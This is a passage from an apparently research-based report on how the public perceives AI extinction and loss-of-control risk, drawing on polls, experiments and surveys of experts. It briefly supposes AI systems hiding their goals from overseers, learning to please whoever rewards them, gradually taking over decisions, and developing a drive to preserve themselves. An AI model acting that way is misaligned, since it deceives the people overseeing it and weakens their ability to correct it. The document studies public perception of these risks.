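The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The figures for experiments 3 and 4 are approximate conversions from the published F statistics, using d ≈ 2√(F/df), where df is the number of participants minus four.

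| Experiment | Participants | Autonomy: perceived harm | Autonomy: support for bans | Sentience: perceived harm | Sentience: support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | +0.28 | no clear effect | – | – |
| 2 | 256 | – | – | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | +0.24 | no clear effect | no clear effect | −0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | +0.11 | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |

Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in every experiment, but the effect was smallest in the largest one, which is usually the most reliable. Autonomy never made people more willing to ban advanced developments such as AI-enhanced humans, but that is weak evidence about their support for safety rules. Corion, which takes an interest in the weather, is also a very mild example of autonomy. An assistant that hid its goals from its boss might have alarmed people much more.

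Participants also attributed capacities to Corion that its description didn't mention. In the first experiment, those who read that it was autonomous rated its ability to feel about 30 points higher on the 100-point scale. In the second, those who read that it had feelings rated its autonomy about 37 points higher. These effects were much smaller in the later experiments, where Pauketat and colleagues specified both capacities. When a description leaves out a capacity, people apparently infer it from the capacities that usually accompany it in humans.

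### Hatred or merely different goals

The technical argument for danger requires only that a machine have the wrong goals, not that it hate anyone. In fiction, the machine usually resents people. The first recorded use of the word "robot" was in a play about robots that rebel against humanity. Some participants who gave a robot metaphor in Cheng and colleagues' study mentioned the Terminator.

The difference matters because someone who thinks danger requires hatred can easily dismiss it on the grounds that machines don't have feelings. Several people in the metaphor study stressed that AI has none. A friendly chatbot would also reassure someone who holds this view, although its friendliness is little evidence of what a more capable system would do to reach a goal.

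The Corion experiments give mixed evidence on whether laypeople think this way. Participants tended to infer feelings from autonomy, which suggests that people find it hard to imagine an indifferent machine with its own goals. News reports that describe AI in human terms may make it harder. But when participants were told that Corion was autonomous and felt nothing, they accepted the description. In the third and fourth experiments, adding feelings to the description did not make AI seem more harmful, so people don't appear to need a machine to have emotions to see it as a threat.

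Neither result shows what motive people have in mind when they picture an AI catastrophe, and pollsters don't seem to have asked. They could find out by describing a catastrophe and offering three explanations: the system came to hate people, it pursued a goal in a way nobody had foreseen, or someone ordered it to cause harm.

### Written rules or training

A layperson who imagines programmers writing every rule won't expect an AI system to pick up unintended goals in training. They will assume that harmful behaviour comes from a bad rule, written carelessly or on purpose, and that finding and deleting that rule would fix it.

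The 21% who told the Searchlight Institute that chatbots follow a script hold something close to this view. The 45% who said chatbots look up answers in a database may or may not share it, because how a chatbot answers is separate from how developers built it. Someone could believe that engineers trained a chatbot to look things up.

Many people associate AI with learning. When Moreira and colleagues combined the words that participants used most often, they got "AI is a human-like computer capable of learning". But learning can mean several things, such as a chatbot remembering what users tell it or continually collecting facts from the internet. Neither of these explains how a system could end up with the wrong goal.

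A few participants in the metaphor study came much closer. One compared AI to a dog that learns tricks because its owner rewards it for "doing good things". This describes one of the main training methods well, and also suggests the problem with it, since a dog may learn to please whoever gives it treats. But comparisons with children (4%) and animals (2%) were rare, and many were about growth, companionship or unpredictability.

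Pollsters sometimes explain the distinction between programmed and learned behavior to respondents. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), which surveys people after briefing them on policy questions, told respondents that early programs followed fixed instructions and that later ones gradually learned from examples. A briefing like this helps people give a considered opinion, but their answers can't show what they believed before it. Surveys have yet to ask people where an AI system's goals come from and whether its developers could simply change them.

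### A sudden attack or a gradual handover

Loss of control could come from a sudden takeover or a gradual handover of decisions, and Americans seem to find the gradual handover easier to believe. In the ABC News poll of October 2026, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, while 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, The Pulse of NH reported. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans shared the worry about decisions, which was more common among people under 50 (67%).

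The comparison is imperfect because the two questions differ in how bad the outcome is, as well as how quickly it would arrive. Extinction could also follow a gradual handover. People may also take losing the ability to decide without AI to mean something personal, like no longer being able to find their way without a phone. One participant in the metaphor study expected AI to make everyone "lazier and less capable over time". Someone can hold that view without imagining that governments and companies might be unable to overrule their own systems.

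People distinguish between using AI and putting it in charge. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey in which respondents were more open to AI helping with some high-stakes decisions than to AI making them on its own. Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the survey report, said that "using a tool and trusting it fully are two different things". The share of people using AI for personal purposes rose from 45% in late 2024 to 68%, and 31% of employed adults said their job required them to use it.

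The figures for work show why a preference for human control may not prevent a handover. An employee whose job requires AI has limited say in how much the company relies on it. Each small step may also seem like mere assistance, even if people end up approving recommendations they can no longer check. The survey shows that people dislike the end state, but it doesn't show whether they think current habits could lead to it. Researchers could test this by describing a sudden takeover and a gradual handover that both end in a permanent loss of human control, and asking people which is more likely.

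### Harm by people or harm by AI alone

Americans worry more about people using AI to do harm than about AI doing harm by itself. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Another 12% offered no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm.

That gap of 19 percentage points is too large to be due to chance. The margin of error for the difference between two answers to the same question is 1.96 × √((*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²)/*n*). With shares of 0.52 and 0.33 among 1,202 people, it is about 5 points. Weighting would widen the margin somewhat, but not to anywhere near 19 points.

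A CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, found the same order. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. Respondents to this poll could express both worries, whereas Quinnipiac's had to choose one, so the 52% may also see danger in autonomous AI.

People also tend to mention human wrongdoing when they describe their fears in their own words. Moreira and colleagues collected written fears before participants saw anyone else's views. Job losses came up most often, with 144 mentions. Irresponsible use, which covers crime, surveillance and exploitation by companies and governments, had 66, and misinformation, mostly deepfakes, had 55. Fears of AI becoming uncontrollable (15 mentions) or gaining consciousness (10) appear only in the results for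 particular subgroups. The researchers conclude that the public fears AI getting out of control, and some people clearly do, but the counts give more support to a fear of what other people will do with it.

Picturing AI as a tool is an obvious explanation, but the evidence doesn't suggest that it is the main one. A hammer does nothing until somebody picks it up, so anyone who thinks of AI as a tool will look for the danger in its user. The Corion experiments offer a little support, since making an assistant autonomous made AI seem somewhat more harmful, but the effect was only 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations. Only about a third of the metaphors described a device or an information store, and most people in CBS News' poll worried about AI acting on its own, which doesn't fit the picture of a tool.

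Other factors may also lead the public to worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting alone. Scams and faked videos are already common, and dangers with familiar examples come to mind more easily. Human attackers also have motives that are easy to understand, such as greed and war. CBS News' *New poll shows Americans are worried about AI harm before midterms* reported that a large share of Americans believe other countries could use AI models to harm humans. Someone might think AI is fully capable of acting alone and still expect a hostile government to cause harm with it first.

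If people choose misuse in Quinnipiac's question because they picture AI as a tool, those who compare it to a hammer should choose misuse far more often than those who compare it to a brain or a wild animal. If they choose it because human wrongdoing is familiar, the two groups should answer much alike. Cheng and colleagues asked about trust and willingness to use AI but not about these fears, and the September pollsters didn't ask for metaphors, so nobody can yet make the comparison, which would take only two questions in the same survey.

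## How people judge dangers they have never experienced

Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so people have to judge the danger indirectly, for example by how easily they can picture it or how much it resembles things they already fear. Psychologists have studied such shortcuts since the 1970s. Eliezer Yudkowsky was among the first to apply this work to human extinction. In *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008), he argued that a series of known errors of judgment would also distort people's thinking about global risks. His evidence came from experiments on other topics, a weakness that much writing on the psychology of AI risk still shares. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025), which covers today's specialised systems, found a lack of systematic research on how people form their views of the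 risk.

### Dread and the unknown

In the 1970s Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to judge 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power and X-rays. Participants rated each one on nine characteristics, including how new the risk is, whether people take it voluntarily, whether they can control it, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. This approach is known as the psychometric paradigm. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* lists all nine characteristics.

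Some of the ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers could summarise them with a few dimensions. Slovic called the two main ones dread and unknown risk. A hazard scores high on dread if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and high on unknown risk if it is new, hard to observe and poorly understood. Participants rated nuclear power at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic. Ratings of dread and of how likely an accident was to be fatal almost perfectly predicted participants' overall judgments of risk.

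Superintelligence would seem to score high on both dimensions, so this theory predicts alarm. Most of the other mechanisms in this section predict neglect.

Later research supports the role of dread more than that of the unknown. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 risks. A dimension much like dread had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk, where 1 is a perfect match. Their second dimension did not fully correspond to Slovic's "unknown", and newness was at least as closely related to the first dimension as to the second. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) found both of Slovic's dimensions, but for half of the hazards, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third dimension.

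In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) tested the theory by asking 300 Italian workers about seven digital hazards, including malware, phishing and generative AI. Only generative AI scored high on both dread and unknown risk, yet participants rated it and internet browsing as the least risky of the seven, which fits the theory poorly. Unknown risk had little or no correlation with perceived riskiness, which may be why AI's novelty did not raise its rating. The researchers described generative AI as a way to create text, images and videos, so the answers reveal little about how people would rate superintelligence.

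Studies disagree on whether people who are familiar with AI worry about it less. *Between AI fear and digital agency*, a survey experiment with 1,800 participants, found that people unfamiliar with generative AI were more afraid of its power over what others believe, and that tech-savvy people saw less risk. But *What concerns people about AI?*, a report by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, found no relationship between how much 403 Americans said they knew about AI and how concerned they were.

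People's general feelings about AI may affect how they judge its dangers more than its novelty does. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that people who see a technology as risky tend to see its benefits as small, and vice versa. The ABC News poll of October 2026 shows the same pattern between parties. The Pulse of NH reported that 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction from AI, while 29% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans saw a big chance that it would make everyday tasks easier. These two questions have no obvious connection, so a general like or dislike of AI may influence both answers. Party loyalty is another possible cause, because President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax".

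This suggests how a technology that sounds dreadful could still be rated low-risk. *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which people's evaluations of AI depended more on how useful they found it than on fears about safety. Someone who relies on a chatbot every day may think well of AI in general, including its safety.

People can also be alarmed by a danger and still neglect it, if alarm and neglect affect different survey measures. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* notes that people dread nuclear war but think it relatively unlikely. Dread of AI might likewise make people say they are concerned without making them rank AI above the cost of living. But any poll result can be explained afterwards by attributing high numbers to dread and low ones to some other bias. To test these theories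 properly, researchers would have to say in advance which measure each mechanism should affect.

### Examples that come to mind

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1973 by having people listen to lists that named 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. When asked which sex had appeared more often, 80 of 99 participants wrongly chose the one with the famous names.

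For AI, this predicts that people will worry more about harms they have heard of than about unprecedented ones, and polls fit the prediction. In experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, participants were more concerned about immediate risks such as job loss than about AI threatening humanity, according to a summary by DIZH, a Swiss digitalisation programme. In the ABC poll, 65% saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, about twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction.

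Things that have already happened are usually more likely than things that never have, so these results do not establish a bias. To test for one, researchers would have to make examples easier to recall without giving people new information, then check whether their estimates changed.

People may easily recall an example they regard as entertainment without treating it as evidence. If they judged likelihood only by how easily they can picture an event, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* should have made an AI takeover seem very likely. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that such films have instead made it seem less likely, by giving audiences the impression that AI takeover belongs with superhero villains.

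### Exponential growth and forecasts of AI

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how fast a quantity grows when it repeatedly multiplies by a constant factor, such as doubling every year. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975) showed people the first few values of a rapidly rising series, such as an invented pollution index, and asked them to predict a later value. Often two-thirds of participants predicted less than 10% of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help.

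Some measures of AI progress have grown exponentially. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) assumes that AI capability doubles every seven months, which would make AI systems over 1,000 times as capable within six years (2^(72/7) ≈ 1,250), and suggests that people may fail to grasp this. But the seven-month figure comes from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and a system that handles tasks 1,000 times as long is not 1,000 times as capable in any agreed sense. The paper also cautions that nobody yet knows whether the trend holds for real-world tasks.

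In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answers were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

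That looks less like exponential growth bias when compared with the same groups' forecasts for the end of 2026. When the survey began on 20 April, the longest tasks that AI could do this reliably took a human 1.5 hours. The public expected that to reach 3 hours by the end of the year, almost the same as the other two groups expected. The table extends each group's short-term forecast both linearly, adding the same number of hours every month, and exponentially, doubling at the same pace.

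| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | 8 hours if growth is linear | 8 hours if growth is exponential | Group's own median for 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | Spring 2029 | End of 2027 | 2037 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | Autumn 2028 | Autumn 2027 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | Summer 2028 | Autumn 2027 | 2028 |

A figure that rises from 1.5 to 3 hours in 8.4 months gains about 0.18 hours a month. At that steady rate, it would take another 28 months to reach 8 hours. If the figure instead doubles every 8.4 months, it would reach 8 hours after 1.4 more doublings, or about a year.

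People who mistook exponential growth for linear growth would have answered 2029. The public's median answer was eight years later, so something else must explain most of the delay. Many respondents may expect progress to slow sharply, or they may have answered the two questions without connecting them. (The median answers to the two questions may also come from different people.) Experts also chose a date later than 2029, though by much less. All three groups may have been too cautious, because on 8 May METR, which runs the benchmark, reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, already above the public's forecast for the end of the year.

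By contrast, 49% of respondents to an autumn 2025 survey expected expert-level AI within two years, and 49% expected superhuman AI within five, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). An expert-level system could presumably complete an eight-hour software task, which the public in the other survey did not expect until 2037. About half of these respondents also expected advanced AI much sooner than experts did. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave an 80% chance that most of the survey's panel would agree before 2100 that AI can outperform top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050.

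The surveys' different definitions may explain part of the contradiction. The Future of Life Institute briefly described expert-level AI to its respondents, some of whom may have thought that a chatbot able to pass a bar exam was nearly there. The other survey's wording, "eight-hour tasks with 80% success", sounds more technical and demanding. But exponential growth bias should make people expect AI later than it will arrive in both surveys, so the contradiction suggests that many people have no settled forecast and work one out from the wording of the question.

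Like laypeople, forecasters and experts have underestimated AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a forecasting contest about MMLU, a test of exam questions from many subjects. Forecasters expected the best score to rise from 44% to 57.1%, but it reached 67.5%. Experts underestimated AI progress by even more. A test score cannot grow exponentially for long because it is capped at 100%, so these errors may have come from ordinary caution.

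The public predicts a smaller impact from AI than experts do, but is also less likely to think the impact will be good. The Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. The public's average was 7.25 and the experts' was 8.06. Only 42% of the public expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts.

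### Thoughts of death

According to terror management theory, reminders of death cause anxiety, and people cope with it by defending their self-esteem and their view of the world. In an early experiment, Abram Rosenblatt and colleagues (1989) asked 22 American judges to set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Judges who had first answered questions about their own death set bail at $455 on average, compared with $50 for the others. The researchers thought the reminder had made the judges more eager to punish someone who had broken their moral rules.

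Trippenbach and colleagues apply the theory to AI and argue that a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will provoke these defences, so most people will dismiss it. The judges' experiment doesn't show this, because it measured how harshly the judges treated an offender, not whether people ignore a warning. The theory is also in some doubt. Richard Klein and colleagues (2022) had 21 laboratories repeat another of its standard experiments and found no clear effect, although supporters of the theory dispute how well the replication tested it.

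Surveys about AI show little sign that people avoid thinking about its dangers. When the Future of Life Institute asked people to rate reasons not to develop advanced AI, the most popular ones concerned human extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power. But rating an item takes only seconds, and someone who does it readily might still avoid a book on the subject.

The history of nuclear weapons is harder to explain with the theory that fear of death keeps people from engaging with a danger. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film, showed Americans dying in a nuclear war, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that it affected opinion and policy. They attribute this to the millions of people then alive who had experienced the Second World War. If personal experience made the difference, fear of death was not what kept people from engaging. The low score for extinction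 in the group's own message test could equally mean that people found the danger hard to believe.

### Relevance to oneself

People remember information better when they relate it to themselves, which is called the self-reference effect. In 1977 T. B. Rogers and colleagues showed participants a series of adjectives and asked a question about each one, such as whether it was in large type, rhymed with another word, or described them. Participants later recalled the most adjectives when they had been asked whether the word described them.

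Trippenbach and colleagues infer that people will struggle to engage with an AI takeover because nothing in their own lives resembles one. This is plausible, but the experiment measured memory for adjectives. Someone can remember a danger well and still think it absurd, or stay afraid after forgetting the details. The effect might help explain why few people mention AI when asked an open question about the causes of extinction, since answering depends on memory. It is much weaker evidence about how likely people think extinction is, or how much they would want a government to do about it.

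Surveys find that people worry more about what AI will do to society than about what it will do to them. This suggests that personal relevance is not the main source of their concern.

### Worry for society and worry for oneself

The Clearer Thinking study asked the same 403 people how concerned they were about AI's effects on society and on their own lives. Travis M. reports that 43% were more concerned about society, 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives, and 54% were equally concerned about both. Other surveys find a smaller gap. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked about AI's effects over the next 20 years, and the ABC poll asked whether AI is good or bad.

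| Survey | Answer | For society | For oneself | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travis M., October 2025 | High concern | 55% | 35% | 20 points |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Negative effect | 40% | 31% | 9 points |
| The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | Bad | 57% | 49% | 8 points |

A common explanation is optimism bias, the belief that bad things are less likely to happen to oneself than to others. Neil Weinstein demonstrated it in 1980 by asking students to compare their chances of various life events with their classmates'. On average, they thought they were less likely to experience the bad ones. Carbone and colleagues found the same for cyber threats. Both IT workers and other employees thought they were at less risk than people of the same age and expertise, which can't be true of a whole group. The IT workers were more optimistic than the other employees.

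The gap in AI surveys could arise without optimism bias, though. If AI eliminated one job in five, each worker would have a 20% chance of losing a job, but the harm to society would be certain. A retired person has no job to lose but may still worry that a grandchild will lose one. To detect optimism bias about AI, pollsters would have to ask people to compare themselves with others in similar circumstances, as Weinstein and Carbone did.

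Many Americans expect harm to themselves as well. In March 2026, 55% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in less than a year (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). In the ABC poll, the gap between views of AI's effect on society and on oneself nearly disappears among the most negative answers: 17% said AI was extremely bad for society, and 15% said it was extremely bad for them.

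There should be no gap for human extinction if it happens within the respondent's lifetime, because someone who expects AI to kill everyone in the next 20 years has reason to worry personally. The gap therefore probably comes from other harms, such as job losses and misinformation, unless people expect extinction to happen after they die. Pollsters could test this by asking people how likely they think AI is to kill them personally.

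### How much people value preventing extinction

People often respond more to whether there are victims than to how many there are. William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked Americans how much they would pay to stop birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If this insensitivity to scale extends to AI, a danger to 8 billion people will not seem close to 1,000 times worse than a danger to 8 million.

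No AI survey seems to have tested this by varying the number of deaths, but psychologists have studied how people think about extinction in general. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) questioned 2,507 people in Britain and the United States for *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares three outcomes:

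- no catastrophe
- a catastrophe that kills 80% of people
- a catastrophe that kills everyone

Almost everyone agrees that the third outcome is the worst. The researchers asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. People who choose the latter think extinction is uniquely bad, because it kills the remaining 20% and prevents every future generation. In the basic version of the question, only about 23% gave that answer.

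The majority's answer is right if only present deaths count, because with a population of 8 billion, the first step kills 6.4 billion people and the second kills 1.6 billion. This makes it different from the mistake about birds. Most participants left out the future. More of them found extinction uniquely bad when the researchers reminded them of the long-term consequences, or when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and most did when told that survival would lead to a utopia.

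In AI policy, then, advocates don't need to persuade people to value distant generations. Most participants already thought humanity should prevent extinction, and billions of deaths are reason enough to do so. But people who judge a catastrophe mainly by its immediate deaths may not be very troubled if humans permanently lose power and everyone survives, even though researchers also count that as an existential risk.

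*How Important Is the End of Humanity?* (Matthew Coleman and colleagues, 2023) measured how highly people prioritize preventing human extinction. Across six studies with 2,541 participants in the United States and China, people wanted society to spend far more on prevention, but saw it as one important issue among several. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and thought it would have to be around 30% before prevention became the top priority. Arguments did little to change these views.

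A 5% chance of losing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 400 million, so anyone who ranked risks by expected deaths would probably make extinction the top priority well before its probability reached 30%. A high threshold can still be reasonable for someone who doubts that governments could do much to lower the risk, since spending the money elsewhere might save more lives.

These findings are consistent with broad support for AI safety rules and the low priority people give AI as an issue. A person who thinks extinction is 5% likely can favour mandatory testing, which would hardly affect them, and still vote based on food prices. The findings are less consistent with The Argument's poll, in which Jain found that few voters who thought AI was likely to cause extinction ranked AI among their top two issues. If "likely" means more than 50%, these voters were well above the 30% threshold.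 Some may have meant a much lower probability, or the threshold people give when researchers ask may have little to do with how they rank political issues.

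## What it means to give a risk too little weight

Underweighting a risk means giving it less probability, priority or action than a stated benchmark supports. A person who thinks human extinction is 5% likely and votes based on food prices may be neglecting a grave danger or making a sensible choice, depending on the benchmark. Critics who say the public underweights a risk therefore have to say what the right weight would be, or they are saying only that they are more worried than other people are.

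### Too low a probability, too low a rank or too little action

People underweight the probability of a risk when they think it is less likely than the evidence suggests. If good evidence put the chance of a disaster at 10%, someone who put it at 0.1% would be making this mistake. The benchmark is a probability estimate, usually from experts or forecasters.

People can also rank a risk below others that matter less. They can do this even with every probability right, for example by ignoring how bad each outcome would be. A benchmark for ranking risks has to include values as well as probabilities, because it compares harms such as lost jobs and lost lives, and AI experts have no special authority over values.

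Finally, people can do too little about a risk given their own beliefs and values. Judging this doesn't require an expert benchmark. Even someone who greatly overestimates a danger can do too little about it by this standard.

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay, describes people who open a chatbot within an hour of hearing that AI could kill everyone. In a Yahoo and YouGov poll, 53% of Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it was likely to become too advanced for humans to control. Yet 85% of respondents who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

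These answers don't conflict, because today's chatbots can be helpful even if a later system is deadly. Using a chatbot isn't clearly inconsistent with fearing extinction either, since one person quitting would barely affect whether companies build superintelligence.

Doing nothing is harder to excuse when something that takes little effort might help. Suppose someone believes that spending an hour writing to a politician would lower the chance of extinction by one in ten billion. With 8 billion people alive, that hour would save 0.8 lives on average, so a person who cares about strangers has a strong reason to write, while a person who cares only about their own survival would gain almost nothing.

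A pollster who wanted to show that people do too little about a risk would have to ask what they think action would achieve and whom they want to protect. In The Argument's poll, some voters called extinction likely but ranked AI low. Some of them may be failing to act on their beliefs, but others may think that politicians can't do anything about the risk.

### Likely losses and large losses

A ranking by likelihood can differ sharply from a ranking by expected loss (probability times size), as the invented figures in this table show.

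| Risk | Chance | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wave of fraud | 50% | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| An economic collapse | 2% | $10 trillion | $200 billion |

The fraud is 25 times as likely as the collapse, but the collapse has 40 times the expected loss. Even someone who correctly says that the collapse probably won't happen should rank it above the fraud if expected loss is the standard. This ranking would hold even if the 2% estimate for the collapse were much too high, because its chance would have to fall to 0.05% before the two expected losses were equal.

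The best use of money depends on how much it would reduce each expected loss, not just on how large that loss is. Suppose that $1 billion could either halve the chance of the fraud or cut the chance of the collapse from 2% to 1.98%. The first option prevents an expected loss of $2.5 billion and the second prevents $2 billion, so fighting the fraud would be slightly better value.

Weighing risks by the size of the possible loss can be abused, because anyone can push a risk to the top of the list by claiming that the loss would be enormous. A probability estimate such as 2% therefore needs evidence behind it. Being unable to rule out a risk doesn't justify giving it a probability of 2% rather than 0.0002%.

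### The argument behind the charge

Someone who uses a survey to argue that the public underestimates a risk from AI relies on three premises:

1. There is a benchmark that people's judgments ought to match.
2. The survey answer measures the weight people give the risk.
3. The answer falls below the benchmark.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true and concern the same risk and the same kind of weight. The benchmark is the main difficulty. Nobody can count past AI catastrophes to work out how often they happen, so critics of the public usually turn to expert opinion, but experts disagree widely.

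### How far experts disagree

For several years the most quoted figure came from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. AI Impacts asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to Kestin and Soares.

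The mean is so much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. For example, five researchers who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60% would produce this median and mean. A layperson who says 10% is therefore above the researchers' median but below their mean, and it isn't obvious which is the proper benchmark.

AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, using answers it had collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported that the mean was 18.3% and the median was 10%. The median had doubled, but the mean had risen by only about 2 points. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when fairly few of them change their answers. Someone who said 7% in both years would have gone from above the median to below it.

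The wording of a question can also change experts' answers by decades. The researchers in this survey gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and AI Impacts isn't sure what caused it. If experts' answers about timing depend this much on wording, their answers about extinction may too.

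Individual experts differ even more:

- Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, puts it below 1%, according to Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, estimates the risk of extinction at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026)).
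- Geoffrey Hinton considers 10% within a decade a reasonable estimate, but adds that "nobody knows how to estimate it", in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

Averaging these figures would be meaningless, because they cover different outcomes, periods and conditions. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the AI Impacts question. Their estimate matches the median researcher's, but the match is not independent evidence, because the models learned from human writing that includes reports of these surveys.

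Field surveyed 111 experts, mostly academics, to find out why they disagree. Their beliefs formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always switch them off. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Laypeople are similarly split between picturing AI as a device and as something with a will.

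In the same survey, however, 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both, and the clusters are not two opposing camps. Someone can reasonably think a danger is exaggerated and still want researchers to work on it.

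### Why 3% and 5% answer different questions

Critics of the AI Impacts figures often cite *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), a survey with apparently contrary results. In summer 2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers to write down the one thing about AI that most worried them. About 3% of the 3,718 answers named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse, 9% for misinformation and 7% for jobs.

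The 3% is a share of people, while the 5% from 2023 is a probability. Suppose 100 researchers all think AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction but worry more about misinformation. The median probability would be 10%, but nobody would name extinction as their greatest worry. If instead three researchers were certain of extinction and the other 97 thought it impossible, 3% might name it but the median probability would be zero.

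The AI Impacts survey of December 2024 gives a real example of this. The researchers' median estimate for extinction or loss of power was 10%, but Portfolio reports that 83% of them saw AI's role in spreading false information as a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. The two surveys agree much more than you would expect from their headline figures.

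The 3% also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* explains that Karanam and her colleagues sorted them by hand into about 50 categories. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk (3.4%). Together these three come to at most 8.4%, which would make them one of the most common worries. That is still a small minority, but with so many categories, even the most common worry had only 11%.

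### What a survey answer measures

Most public polls offer phrases instead of numbers, so their answers are hard to compare with expert probabilities. In the Politico poll covered by The Express Tribune, someone who called the risk "moderate" could mean 5%, which was the median researcher's estimate in 2023, or 30%, which is far higher. The answer alone can't show whether they give the risk too little weight or too much.

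Agreement with a statement doesn't show how people rank a risk either. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction from AI in July 2023, and that only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Respondents in both surveys could agree without ranking AI above anything else.

Comparing numerical estimates can mislead if they cover different outcomes. In the studies by Matthew Coleman and colleagues, the median American put the chance of human extinction from any cause this century at 5%. This is lower than the AI researchers' 10% for AI alone, but the researchers' figure had no deadline and also covered outcomes where people survive without power. The chance of "extinction or disempowerment" can't be lower than the chance of extinction, and may be much higher.

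*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even a catastrophe that killed billions would not be literal extinction if some humans survived. The public and the researchers could therefore agree on how likely each possible future is and still give these two different numbers.

### When experts and the public answer the same questions

The fairest comparisons use the same questions for the public and experts. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts on 71 short statements about what AI will do within ten years. Participants rated each development on six-point scales for likelihood, risk, benefit and how positive or negative it would be. The researchers converted the ratings to scores from −100 to +100, so the likelihood scores are not probabilities.

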